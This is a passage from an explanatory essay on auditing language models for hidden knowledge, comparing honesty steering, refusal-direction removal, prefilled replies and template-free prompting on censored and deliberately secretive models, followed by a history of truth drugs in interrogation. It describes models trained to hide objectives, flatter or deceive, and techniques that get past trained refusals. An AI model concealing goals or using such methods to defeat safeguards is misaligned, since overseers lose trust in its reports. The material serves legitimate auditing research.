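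| | Reference facts in one answer | Answers with a false claim | Refusals | Facts right over ten answers | Facts wrong over ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% | 68.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, steered | 61.8% | 24.8% | 2.2% | 84.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, steered | 23.0% | 46.4% | 9.7% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (uncensored) | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

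A false claim here is a statement that contradicts a reference fact. A fact counts as right if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it over ten answers.

The vector contained nothing about Tibet or Tiananmen, so the additional facts must have come from the models. Random noise at the same depths had so little effect that Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their main comparison, which suggests that the vector's direction mattered and not just the fact that the models were perturbed.

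But steering did not make the answers reliable. A quarter of the larger model's steered answers still contained a false claim. For the smaller model the share was nearly half, no lower than without steering. The smaller model refused less often when steered, so it had more chances to be wrong. Among its answers that were not refusals, the share with a false claim fell only slightly, from about 55% to 51%.

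The figures for ten answers better show how far to trust a particular statement. When the smaller model took a position on a reference fact, it was right 38% of the time without steering and 52% with it. For the larger model, the figures were 76% and 90%. An auditor without the reference list could put some trust in the larger model's steered answers but almost none in the smaller model's, and would not know which kind of model was answering.

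Casademunt and colleagues also tested versions of the models without their "refusal direction", the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. To erase a direction *r* of length 1, one subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

*h′ = h − (h·r)r*

Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in both models. The share of answers with a false claim fell from 36.6% to 23.4% in the larger model but rose from 45.4% to 57.8% in the smaller one. Among the smaller model's answers that were not refusals, the share barely changed (55% before, 58% after), so it seems to have answered the questions it had previously refused about as unreliably as the rest. This resembles Kazei's experiment, in which a model steered away from refusal mostly made things up. However, the results reflect two changes, because the models were also lightly fine-tuned afterward to repair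 the damage from removing the direction.

The honesty direction is only an approximation. Casademunt and colleagues used the same kind of pairs to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. It flagged 86% of the larger model's untruthful answers as deceptive, but also 43% of its truthful ones. If such a direction partly tracks something else, such as the topic or how guarded the wording is, steering along it will change that too.

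### Conflicting results on dishonest models

Steering with honesty vectors did worse than the simpler methods of fine-tuning and prompting in a comparison that Anthropic published in November 2025. The comparison covered 32 models trained or instructed to be dishonest in different ways. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding suitable prompts brought it to 65%.

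*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* attributes the weak result to poorly chosen examples and layers. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios, had the model answer each one under an honest and a malicious instruction, and computed the vector from its answers. They tested it on *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, separately from whether those beliefs are correct. Honesty rose from 53.6% to 81.2%, which means steering removed about 60% of the dishonest answers. In Anthropic's comparison, steering removed about 15%.

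The most relevant test for auditors used AuditBench, whose models hide behaviours such as flattery. An AI investigator found the hidden behaviour 42% to 44% of the time without steering and 83% to 91% of the time with the new vector. AuditBench's own honesty vector lowered the rate slightly, to between 35% and 39%. The researchers computed their vector on the original Llama model, before anyone planted the behaviours, so the specific details that the steered models revealed about them came from the models' own training rather than from the vector.

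That is the strongest evidence that steering can surface knowledge, but the test conditions favoured steering. The test used only AuditBench's document-trained models, which confess more readily than the others. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the discovery rate doesn't measure how often the same vector would make a model without one admit to flattery. This is worth checking because the vector's training examples contrast honest behaviour with malicious behaviour.

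Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many existing dishonest test models do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If a model has no true belief behind its false statement, even a perfect honesty vector cannot reveal one, so its failure is little evidence about steering. Success is also hard to interpret, because the model may have learned a new answer pattern rather than a secret.

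### What honesty steering does to ordinary answers

An auditor who relies on a steered model also needs to know what steering does when the model has nothing to hide. The 2026 study compared three ways of applying its vector. Uniform steering adds the same push to every token. The alternatives first measure how far each activation lies along the honesty direction, *p = h·w*, where *w* has length 1, and act only if *p* falls below a threshold *m*. Target steering then moves the activation to a fixed point *t* on the honest side:

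*h′ = h + (t − p)w, if p < m*

Mirror steering pushes an activation across the threshold by an amount proportional to *m − p*, so one that is only just on the dishonest side barely moves.

For everyday requests, a judge compared Llama's answers with and without steering. If steering did no harm, the steered answers should win half the time. They won about 42% of the time with mirror steering, but only about 9% with uniform or target steering. Many activations from ordinary, harmless answers lay near the threshold or on its dishonest side, so target steering altered answers that needed no correction.

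This damage makes one of the study's most striking results harder to interpret. In the game Among Us, impostors have to deceive the other players to win, and steering two impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%. The researchers attribute the change to honesty and say that their selective methods avoid the loss of coherence that uniform steering causes. But the 95% came from target steering, which had damaged Llama's ordinary answers about as much as uniform steering had. A badly damaged impostor could also lose by playing poorly, so the 80% win rate under mirror steering is more trustworthy.

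On ordinary factual questions, steering towards truth usually changes little. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an older steering method on three Llama-based chat models and four sets of questions. The method trains probes to separate correct from incorrect answers, then pushes selected parts of the model along the probes' directions. Performance was measured with a score that combines accuracy with willingness to decline when unsure. Even at the best of five strengths, chosen after seeing the results, the score changed by only −1.6 to +4.8 points. The much larger gains on censored topics are easier to explain if steering released facts that training had suppressed, although those experiments used different models and vectors.

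They also found that the right steering strength varied from question to question. Llama 2 answered some questions correctly only within a certain range of strengths, and no strength helped it identify the red flag with a gold star. An auditor looking for a secret would not know which strength to trust. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained a separate classifier to choose among the answers or decline to give one, but this required thousands of questions with known answers.

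Steering can also reduce accuracy when the prompt is misleading. The November 2025 highlights describe an experiment on trivia questions with cues pointing to wrong answers. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, subtracted one weight change from the other, and added the result to the model's weights. This raised the share of correct answers from 66% to 76% without reducing baseline accuracy, whereas activation steering with a similar effect degraded performance.

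There may also be no single honesty direction that works in every situation. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found separate steering directions for white lies, malicious lies, omissions and outright false statements. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that a direction separating true from false statements carried over well between short conversations that ended in a lie, but poorly to some other formats. A vector made from outright lies might therefore miss a model that conceals a fact by leaving it out, so getting no disclosure from one vector is very weak evidence that the model is concealing nothing.

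### Steering with the traces of training

Some vectors contain specific content that the auditor did not choose. For example, Minder and colleagues took activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its original, and these turned a joke about a barista towards cake baking. They added the differences while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests, at the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. The model's steered answers were much more similar to the fine-tuning data in subject and style than its unsteered ones.

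The content comes from the model's training, so an auditor who sees cakes in the steered text has learned something true without having suspected it. But the text is not the model's report of what it had learned, since nobody asked for one and the model did not have to recall a fact or stop concealing one. Subtracting the activations had already isolated the trace of cake baking, and steering turned that trace into readable sentences. Patchscope's lists of words give similar information without any conversation.

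The details in the steered sentences are also unreliable. A vector that pushes towards cake baking will make a model write about cakes, and the model will fill in temperatures and ingredients that it knows or invents. To see how much the fine-tuned model contributes, an experimenter could add the same vector to the original model. If the original also writes about cakes, the subject comes from the vector. If only the fine-tuned model states the planted false facts, those facts come from its own knowledge.

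For a Taboo model, a trace of "moon" in the activation differences would be good evidence that training involved the moon. It would not show whether the moon was a secret, a hint or just a common subject in the training data. The auditor could then question the model about the moon without the steering vector, so that any further details could not have come from the vector.

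## Do simpler methods surface more knowledge with fewer false statements?

Noise, amplification and steering all change the model, so a surprising answer may come from the change rather than from what the model knows. Auditors can avoid this problem by changing only the text that the model continues. Cywiński et al. and Casademunt et al. tried several such methods on the same models they perturbed, and the best of these methods usually recovered more knowledge than noise or steering did.

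### Changing the text instead of the model

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers showing where each turn begins. Ordinary users write only their own turns, but an auditor with fuller access can write any part of the text and let the model continue from there.

| Method | What the auditor writes | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | A question about the secret and the start of the assistant's answer, "My secret is:" | The rest of the answer |
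| Sampling the user's side | The same question, a refusal that invites the user to guess, and the start of the user's reply, "Yes, it's:" | The rest of the user's reply |
| Completion without a chat template | A plain document that quotes an evasive "Chinese AI" and breaks off where an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer | The second answer |
| Few-shot prompting | Sixteen general questions with true answers, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and then the real question | An answer to the real question |

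Sampling the user's side of the conversation and dropping the chat template both let the model write as someone other than the assistant. The model was trained to keep a secret as the assistant, so it may not keep it in another role.

Prefill works differently. The chance that a model begins with a certain opening and continues with the word *w* is

*P(opening, w | question) = P(opening | question) × P(w | question, opening)*

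Training a model to refuse mainly lowers the chance that it starts to reveal the secret. For example, if a model began with "My secret is:" once in 100,000 answers and then stated the true secret nine times out of ten, it would reveal the secret this way about once in 110,000 answers. If the auditor wrote that opening for the model, the rate would rise to nine in ten.

The second factor limits the method. If training has also made the secret word unlikely, the opening alone won't make the model say it. And some word will follow the opening even if the model has no secret, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1.

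### Why Taboo resisted

Cywiński and colleagues tested these methods the same way they tested noise. The auditor received the model's ordinary reply to a direct demand, plus either a second reply obtained with the method under test or a reading of the model's activations. The score for the encoded instruction measures how close in meaning the best of five guesses came to it, so it is not a success rate.

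| What the auditor saw | Secret word guessed | Encoded instruction (score out of 100) | User's gender guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| With examples of an assistant revealing secrets | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| With a prefilled reply | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| With a reply from the user's side | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |
| With the best reading of activations | 4.1% | 52.2 | 87.0% |

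The gender result is strong evidence of disclosure because it averages over the female and male versions of the model.

The result for the encoded instruction is weaker evidence. The instruction was in the prompt, and the prefill, "This secret side constraint decodes to:", led the model to decode it. Llama could already decode some Base64 before fine-tuning, and the researchers tested the original models as a control only for activation readings, not for prefills. The prefill clearly overcame the trained refusal, but the model may have recovered the instruction partly through an ordinary ability to decode Base64.

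The wording of the opening also matters a great deal. On practice questions about gender, the ten openings tested scored between 44.6% and 88.0%, averaging 59%. Five scored 53.3% or less, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers could pick the best opening because they knew the answers. An auditor who had to choose blindly would have done much worse than the 95.5% in the table.

On Taboo, all ten openings scored effectively zero, because training had suppressed the English word as well as teaching the model to refuse. Cywiński and colleagues tried asking for a foreign word only after noticing that the "gold" model occasionally gave one. They tested 20 languages and found that the request worked only with the prefill, since the model otherwise refused. They consider this a peculiarity of how they trained the Taboo models. Recognizing a stray foreign word as the right answer also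 required knowing the secret.

### Reading activations without changing them

Auditors can also read a model's activations without changing them. One method, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into token scores. This produces a list of words the model represents at that point, whether or not it later writes them. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into features with short descriptions, such as "references to precious metals."

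When the Taboo models were giving hints, the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42% to 84%. When the gender models answered everyday questions, feature descriptions raised it from 52% to 85%. The researchers then showed the auditor the same kinds of readings from the original models, before fine-tuning. These readings did not help with gender, and success on Taboo fell to 19% with the logit lens and to 9% with words taken from the autoencoder. They helped slightly only with the encoded instruction, for the reason given earlier.

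This control shows that the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. The drop on Taboo shows that an auditor can be misled without any false statement from the model. The instructions told the auditor that the listed words often included the secret, so it apparently relied on irrelevant words instead of good hints.

Readings helped much less when the auditor demanded the word outright. A model can refuse without using the secret, in which case its activations may contain little of it. Some readings were also ambiguous. For the model trained to treat users as men, one method often ranked words associated with women above those associated with men.

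### A harder test

Sheshadri and colleagues compared similar tools on their AuditBench models. An AI investigator using ordinary chat succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Access to prefill, user-side sampling or plain text completion did not help, partly because the investigator made poor use of them. It often prefilled words that the audited model would probably have written anyway, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

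When another model wrote many varied prompts for these tools, success rose to 52% with prefill, 53% with user-side sampling and 58% with text completion. In one case of user-side sampling, the model that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback wrote messages from invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated people from different laboratories. The invented users reflected the model's training data and were not an admission of its behavior, but they gave the investigator a hypothesis to check on the unaltered model.

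Most of the gains came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger of two methods for training them not to confess, no tool raised success by more than about two percentage points. Steering with the benchmark's own honesty vector lowered overall success to 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't been trained to commit, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

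### True and false answers about censored topics

The censored Chinese models allow a direct comparison of how much true and false information each method elicits. In the table, "reliability" is the share of reference facts a model got right over ten answers, counting only the facts on which it took a position.

| | Facts in one answer, 32B | Answers with a false claim, 32B | Reliability, 32B | Facts in one answer, 8B | Answers with a false claim, 8B | Reliability, 8B |
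|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 44.9% | 36.6% | 76% | 14.1% | 45.4% | 38% |
| Steering | 61.8% | 24.8% | 90% | 23.0% | 46.4% | 52% |
| Prompt asking for honesty or neutrality | 57.2% | 35.2% | 80% | 17.3% | 36.2% | 39% |
| Prefill | 52.3% | 29.0% | 84% | 21.5% | 48.3% | 50% |
| User's side | 46.6% | 40.6% | 72% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 47% |
| No chat template | 53.5% | 16.9% | 92% | 29.2% | 29.4% | 73% |
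| Few-shot | 72.3% | 20.7% | 91% | 33.7% | 48.4% | 57% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 55.4% | 32.9% | 82% | 52.3% | 37.0% | 78% |

For the larger model, few-shot prompting brought out more facts than steering and slightly fewer false claims. Completion without a chat template produced the fewest false claims of any method that clearly increased the number of facts. For the smaller model, fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty recovered the most facts, but it changes the model's weights. Even the best results have a false claim in about one answer in six, compared with one in 26 for the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini.

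Sampling the user's side worked very well on planted secrets but failed here. The smaller model wrote very short user messages with hardly any facts, which explains its low rate of false claims. The larger model usually finished the user's message and then wrote an assistant's answer, which it censored as usual. A short user message can easily reveal a planted secret such as a single word or a gender, but it has no room for an account of a massacre.

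The success of template-free completion may not show that the method recovers knowledge. The document states that the first answer followed the Communist Party's line and that a more objective answer would differ. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the model tended to answer falsely, so the model would often be correct if it simply contradicted the official position. They could add questions on which the official account is true to test whether the method recovers knowledge or encourages contradiction.

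The honest examples in few-shot prompts may contribute little to the method's effect. Filling the context with random chat also made the answers noticeably more honest, and going from 16 examples to 32 made the answers worse. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a long context impairs the model's ability to censor. Noise is supposed to do the same, but a long context seems to do it without making the text incoherent.

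The two text-only methods also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1 initially gave 14.8% of the reference facts and made a false claim in 37.6% of its answers. With few-shot prompting, these figures were 74.4% and 13.1%. Without a chat template, they were 61.8% and 5.6%. Few-shot prompting was less effective on Qwen3.5-397B, which still made false claims in 31.0% of its answers.

### Asking the model to check its own answers

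A censored model can also help sort true answers from false ones. Casademunt and colleagues took ordinary answers that were clearly truthful or untruthful and asked the model to judge each one as if another system had written it. The larger model flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and 8.3% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1-mini did only somewhat better, flagging 89.8% and 6.1%.

Suppose an auditor has 100 such answers, 40 of them untruthful. The larger model would pass about 55 truthful answers and 8 untruthful ones, reducing the untruthful share from 40% to about 12%. This filter needs no perturbation or reference list, but the auditor still cannot tell which eight of the passed answers are untruthful.

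Asking for a confession worked much less well. When the researchers asked the larger model whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, it answered yes after 77.6% of untruthful answers but also after 27.0% of truthful ones. The smaller model answered yes after 20.5% of untruthful answers and 51.6% of truthful ones, so its confessions were evidence that an answer was truthful.

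### An opening that assumes there is a secret

The opening "My secret is" presupposes that the model has a secret. A model without one still has to complete the sentence, and a fluent completion will probably name a secret. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested something close to this by giving a model a false secret to fall back on.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 tasks with a hidden objective in its prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more. When they began its answer with "My secret objective is", the model revealed every detail in all four tasks. They then added a decoy, an innocent second objective that the model could cite if it let slip that it had an objective. With the same opening, the model mentioned the decoy in 97% to 100% of trials, often with invented details. In three of the four tasks, the share of true details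 recovered fell by 40% to 48%. The model often corrected itself in its last answer, but an auditor who stopped at the first answer would have recorded a plausible but false objective.

The decoy was in the prompt, so this experiment does not measure how often a model with no secret will make one up. To measure that, an auditor would have to give the same opening to models with no secret or a different one.

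The auditor also cannot rely on the model to say that it did not write the prefilled opening. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models do not mention that someone else wrote part of their side of a conversation unless the question raises the possibility.

Asking a question that the model can answer with "no" is less likely to produce false statements. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it sometimes gave a false answer and then admitted it when asked. They then gave it the same kinds of tasks and a multiple-choice question about whether it had a hidden objective. The model admitted to a hidden objective almost every time it had one. It claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases when it had none, a false-alarm rate that the prefill experiments did not measure. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending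 on the task. These objectives were in the prompt, so the method might do worse on an objective learned in training.

### Adding amplification to a prefill

Hopkins and colleagues reached 97.7% on the user's gender and 53.4% on the encoded instruction when they combined amplified reasoning with an opening that did not announce a secret. Such an opening allows the model to answer that it has no secret, so it should also lead to fewer fabrications, though the study did not test this on models without secrets.

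It is unclear how much amplification contributed to the gender result, since Cywiński and colleagues reached 95.5% on a different model with a prefill alone. Hopkins and colleagues think direct openings such as "The secret is" work badly with amplification because they commit the model to an answer before it can reason, so amplification causes harm without helping.

This may also be why adding a prefill lowered disclosure on Taboo from 25.5% to 9.4%, since an opening written by someone else could cut short the search that led the amplified model to "gold". Auditors have a reason to keep amplification in reserve, because it did best on the secret that prefills handled worst. Text-only methods are a better first step than the random weight changes that Hopkins and colleagues recommend, because they need fewer resources and damage to the model cannot explain any false answers they produce.

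## What did narcoanalysis show, and how far does the comparison with models hold?

A century ago, police and psychiatrists were weighing whether to question people patiently or drug them. In narcoanalysis, a doctor sedates someone and questions them while they are half conscious. Psychiatrists used it to help patients recover memories, and police used it to get confessions. None of the drugs they tried reliably made people tell the truth. A few researchers tested such drugs on people whose secrets they already knew, and these tests are the closest human counterpart to the experiments that plant secrets in language models.

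### From scopolamine to barbiturates

The first widely known "truth serum" was scopolamine, a plant drug that doctors gave to women in labour. According to Distillations' *Stranger Than Fiction* (2015), the Texas obstetrician Robert House noticed its effect on speech in 1916, when he asked a new father where to find some scales and the sedated mother answered.

House later explained how he thought the drug worked. In his account, a question travels along the hearing nerve to the part of the brain that stores the answer, and the brain sends the answer to the tongue. A person can use willpower to hold the answer back or reason to lie, but without these faculties "the replies are automatic". The theory assumes that the brain stores the answer intact, that lying needs faculties that honest answering does not, and that the drug disables those faculties before anything else.

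In February 1922 House gave scopolamine to two prisoners in the Dallas county jail. Bimmerle (1961), in *"Truth" Drugs in Interrogation*, a review released by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), writes that both men denied the charges under the drug and that courts later acquitted them. Alvarez-Cruz (2025), in *The US intelligence agencies' search for the "truth serum", 1941-1973*, instead writes that one was an admitted thief who denied a further robbery, and that the other man's statement freed him from a 15-year sentence. House concluded that a patient under scopolamine "cannot create a lie", but on either account, two denials could not show that a guilty man would confess.

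In 1924 House told a meeting of anaesthetists about 500 tests. According to Today in Science History's *Robert Ernest House*, he claimed a success rate of over 50% in identifying criminals. That figure means little unless we know how many people were guilty, since a coin toss would also classify people correctly half the time.

Scopolamine caused hallucinations, blurred vision and a mouth so dry that talking was hard. Interrogators turned to barbiturates, sedatives that act as anaesthetics in larger doses. By 1935 the head of Michigan's crime laboratory was using them on reluctant suspects. The usual choices were sodium amytal and thiopental (Pentothal). In the Second World War, psychiatrists also gave barbiturates to traumatised soldiers to help them relive combat.

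Bimmerle gives a more plausible version of House's theory. Barbiturates seem to depress all nerve cells alike, but they most affect activity that depends on long chains of cells, as the most complex mental activity does. Suppose that answering honestly needs a chain of 5 steps and lying needs one of 20. If a light dose leaves each step working 95% of the time, the honest answer succeeds 77% of the time and the lie 36%. If a heavier dose leaves each step working 85% of the time, the figures are 44% and 4%. At some doses, then, lies would nearly always fail while honest answers often succeeded. But this holds only if lying is more complex than answering honestly, and a simple refusal or a well-rehearsed story may not be.

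The useful range of doses was narrow. Three to five times the dose that calms a person will put them to sleep. Doses in between slur speech and disrupt thinking. Psychiatrists worked with patients in this state, usually by putting them to sleep first and questioning them as they woke. The state could last only a few minutes unless the doctor slowly injected more of the drug.

Intelligence agencies tried other drugs. In 1943 an agent of the Office of Strategic Services, a wartime forerunner of the CIA, gave cigarettes laced with cannabis extract to a New York drug dealer, who talked for two hours about his business. The agency then tried the extract on 30 Americans it suspected of being Communists, and five admitted to Communist sympathies. We can't credit the drug with those admissions without knowing how many of the 30 had such sympathies and how many would have admitted them after smoking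 an ordinary cigarette. Alvarez-Cruz reviews US research up to 1973 on scopolamine, cannabis, mescaline and LSD and finds no conclusive evidence that any of them was a truth serum.

### Tests on people with known secrets

Gottschalk (1961) reviewed the scientific literature in *The Use of Drugs in Interrogation* and found only four studies of drug-induced confessions worth reporting. One was about soldiers who faked illness. The other three, by Gerson and Victoroff (1948), Redlich, Ravitz and Dession (1951), and Clark and Beecher (1957), tested whether people would reveal something they were deliberately hiding. Dimsdale's *Extracting information with drugs* also describes a simpler trial on newspaper reporters in New Orleans.

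| Test | Who took part | Drug | What they hid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, 1924 | Reporters | Scopolamine | True answers, behind false ones they had memorised | They gave the true answers |
| Gerson and Victoroff | 17 soldiers in a psychiatric hospital ward | Sodium amytal | Their part in alleged offences | 9 later stood by their confessions and 8 withdrew them |
| Redlich and colleagues | 9 students and professionals | Sodium amytal | A shameful event, behind a cover story | 6 kept to the cover story, 1 mixed it with the truth and 2 told the truth |
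| Clark and Beecher | 20 male students | 11 drugs, alone and in combination | Personal facts, an invented military secret and a shameful event | Nobody gave up the military secret, but names slipped out twice and two cover stories gave the truth away |

The reporters' failure to lie is the best evidence for House's theory. But their false answers were newer memories than their true ones. Scopolamine causes confusion, so it may have made the reporters lose track of their lies without making them any more willing to tell the truth.

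The test by Gerson and Victoroff was the most realistic of the four because its subjects were soldiers facing real charges. A psychiatrist at Fort Dix in New Jersey told them that they had to submit to amytal but that nobody would use their statements in court. He let each man fall asleep, brought him back to a mumbling half-consciousness and began with harmless topics. The men were least discreet for five to ten minutes at a time, after which he could inject more amytal and start again. If a soldier denied the charge, the psychiatrist ignored the denial and reworded the question. Sometimes he pretended the man had already confessed and asked him to fill in the details.

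Soldiers upheld nine confessions and withdrew eight, but these counts do not measure how often the drug produced the truth. A guilty man had good reason to withdraw a true confession once he was sober, and another man might have stood by a false one because he thought it was too late to deny it. Gerson and Victoroff concluded that a doctor could not tell which of two contradictory stories was true without investigating outside the interview.

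Redlich and colleagues, at Yale, asked each volunteer to tell a true story about something shameful and then invent a cover story. A second interviewer, who knew only the general theme, questioned the volunteers while they were under amytal. One graduate student felt guilty about spending his parents' savings on political causes. Under the drug, he kept to his cover story that the money had paid for his girlfriend's abortion. An interviewer could easily have taken this for a confession, because it was embarrassing and, like the truth, involved misusing his parents' money.

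Two of the nine volunteers told the true story. With so few people, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%, and some of them might have told it to a persistent interviewer without any drug. Gottschalk reports that well-adjusted volunteers lied better than guilt-ridden ones. Bimmerle adds that the neurotic volunteers confessed more easily, but the same people also admitted to offences they had never committed.

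Clark and Beecher gave their students drugs that included thiopental, alcohol, morphine and mescaline, and questioned them for four to eight hours. The students wrote down their secrets beforehand and had to state them again at the end, so that the researchers could check that they had not forgotten them. The doses at times made the students delirious, panicky or nearly unconscious, but as long as they could hear the interviewer, they recognised the questions about their secrets and refused to answer. Relatives' names slipped out only during rambling under scopolamine and thiopental together, and an interrogator who did not already know the names would have had to pick them out of the rest of the talk.

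Even if none of 20 people reveals a secret, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Gottschalk also points out that the students may have felt safe with a responsible doctor. A prisoner would be more frightened but would also have more to lose by talking.

Everyone in the three studies was hiding something or had been accused of something, so the studies could not measure how often a drugged person with no secret will confess to one. The evidence on false confessions comes from individual cases.

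### How drugged statements misled questioners

Some people kept lying under the drugs. *Truth Serum* (MacDonald, 1955), which drew on MacDonald's work as a psychiatrist for Colorado's courts, describes a man whom police arrested in a stolen car with a bloodstained boot. He claimed amnesia. Under sodium amytal he said that he had found the car's owner dead and buried him for fear of being blamed. According to Bimmerle, the man seemed almost to enjoy the examination and asked for more of the drug. He later confessed to the murder.

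*Drug Induced Statements* (Geis and Kamm, 1961) reports a survey of 350 members of the American Psychiatric Association, of whom 142 replied. No respondent thought it impossible to resist questioning under narcosis, and 67% called it "quite" or "highly" possible. Yet 51% considered narcoanalysis at least moderately valid for judging whether someone was telling the truth. These opinions are compatible if the drug exposes some liars and misses others. But then a denial under the drug is poor evidence of innocence. House had used the test to clear suspects, and MacDonald advised against doing so.

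Other people stated fantasies as fact. One Fort Dix soldier talked about a child who did not exist, and another threatened to kill a stepfather who had been dead for a year. A psychiatrist in Geis and Kamm's survey recalled a patient who accused her grandfather of incest, although both her grandfathers had died before she was born. Dates and places were especially unreliable because the drug disturbed the patients' sense of time.

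Some false statements rearranged true details. Another soldier confessed to taking part in a robbery when he had only bought goods from the robbers. Gottschalk describes a study of recorded interviews that found the same kind of rearrangement under deep barbiturate narcosis. Patients broke up words, phrases and ideas and joined the pieces in ways that often made no sense.

Questioners also suggest answers to the people they question. MacDonald warns that a suggestible suspect may agree if a policeman says confidently, "You did steal the money, didn't you?" Repeating the accusation increases the risk. If an innocent but drugged man agrees with an accusation one time in twenty, a questioner who ignores his denials and asks in twenty different ways has a 64% chance of getting at least one yes, assuming the answers are independent. The British psychiatrist William Sargant deliberately used suggestion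 in therapy. He recommended giving drugged patients an altered version of their past, which they accepted as true and reacted to with real emotion.

Finally, the drug's chemical effects may not have caused some of the confessions. In studies of pain and other symptoms, between 30% and 50% of people felt better after taking a placebo. Gottschalk supposed that a placebo might make interrogation easier about as often, but Bimmerle knew of no study that had tested this. Police experience suggests that belief in the drug's power mattered. In a US government report of 1931, an officer said that many suspects talked when he threatened to inject them with scopolamine by force. A drug also gave people an excuse to confess without losing face.

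The setting could even reverse a drug's effect. In one experiment Gottschalk describes, former addicts took a reaction-time test after an injection of pentobarbital, a barbiturate. The drug slowed them down when they had already received their reward, but sped them up when the reward depended on their speed. If incentives can reverse a drug's effect on such a simple task, results from a trusting patient are a poor guide to how a hostile suspect will behave.

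### Leads and the law

Defenders of narcoanalysis argued that a statement could be useful without being reliable. A reviewer quoted by Gottschalk wrote that confessions made under drugs were often true and often produced facts that helped a prosecutor, although interpreting them took skill. An internal memorandum from the CIA's ARTICHOKE project, which studied drugs for interrogation, similarly states that the questioner often needs only one small piece of information.

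The murderer MacDonald described shows the strength and limits of this argument. Under the drug, the man described the place in New Mexico where he had buried the body, and the police found it there. He could not have named the place by luck, so the discovery showed that he knew about the burial. But it did not support the rest of his story, in which someone else had killed the victim. MacDonald thought the police would soon have learned as much without drugs. He also warned that a false confession could interrupt an investigation at a crucial time and let the real criminal escape.

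Others with long experience agreed that the drugs added little. Fred Inbau, a law professor who had taken part in such tests, thought the drugs worked only on people who would have told the truth under proper questioning anyway. Roy Grinker and John Spiegel, who used narcoanalysis more than any other military psychiatrists during the war, found they could almost always get the same material without drugs if they had enough time.

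In 1926 a Missouri court upheld the exclusion of a truth-drug interview in which House had concluded that an alleged rapist was innocent, and the judge called the evidence "clap-trap". Geis and Kamm counted at least 25 more appeals about drug-induced statements between 1950 and 1961. American courts generally refused to accept such statements as proof of what had happened, but were more willing to let psychiatrists use the drugs to assess a defendant's sanity. The psychiatrists in the survey trusted that use least, and 59% considered it invalid.

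In Townsend v. Sain (1963), a young heroin addict had confessed to murder after a police doctor injected him with phenobarbital and scopolamine to treat withdrawal. The US Supreme Court held that a confession caused by a drug with the effects of a truth serum is inadmissible, even if nobody intended that effect.

Indian police continued to use narcoanalysis in prominent cases. In Selvi v. State of Karnataka (2010), the country's Supreme Court ruled that nobody may be forced to undergo it. Even if someone consents, a court may not admit their statements as evidence, but it may admit facts that the police later discover using those statements. In Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar (2025), the Supreme Court overturned an order accepting a police plan to test all the accused. It added that the report of a voluntary test cannot by itself support a conviction.

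The Missouri judge doubted that the drugs worked. The later rulings rest mainly on free will and the right not to incriminate oneself, which exclude true confessions as well as false ones, so the rulings are weak evidence about accuracy. But the Indian distinction between a statement and what the police find by following it up resembles the defenders' argument about leads.

### What carries over to models

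House's theory is almost the same as the hypothesis of fragile concealment. Bimmerle's objection to truth drugs is also the main objection to perturbation. He writes that drugs weaken the will to resist, "but they do so indiscriminately", so they also disrupt the information the interrogator wants.

The experiments on people suggest that the theory should work only if concealment is harder to keep up than the knowledge it covers, so that concealment breaks first. The New Orleans reporters had to remember new answers in place of old ones, while Clark and Beecher's students only had to refuse or to repeat a prepared story. A prepared story is itself a memory, so it survives if other memories do.

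Similarly, noise worked better on models following an instruction to fail than on models that had learned concealment in training. The resemblance does not prove a common cause, but it is a reason not to assume that perturbation always disrupts concealment first.

As with models, hidden skills are easier to expose than hidden facts. Gottschalk and Bimmerle cite a report that sodium amytal helped doctors find out whether someone was pretending not to understand English. A person who responds sensibly to a question in English must understand it.

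The right dose is hard to choose for both drugs and perturbations. At Fort Dix, the soldiers cooperated only at high doses, which made them mumble and wander off the subject. There may have been no useful dose, as with the locked mathematics model, which lost its ability before the lock failed. People also respond differently to the same dose. In another study that Gottschalk describes, introverted neurotic people needed 6.4 milligrams of amytal per kilogram of body weight before their speech slurred, and the other groups needed less. Slurred speech was therefore a better guide than the size of the injection, just as the change in a model's output is a better guide than *α*.

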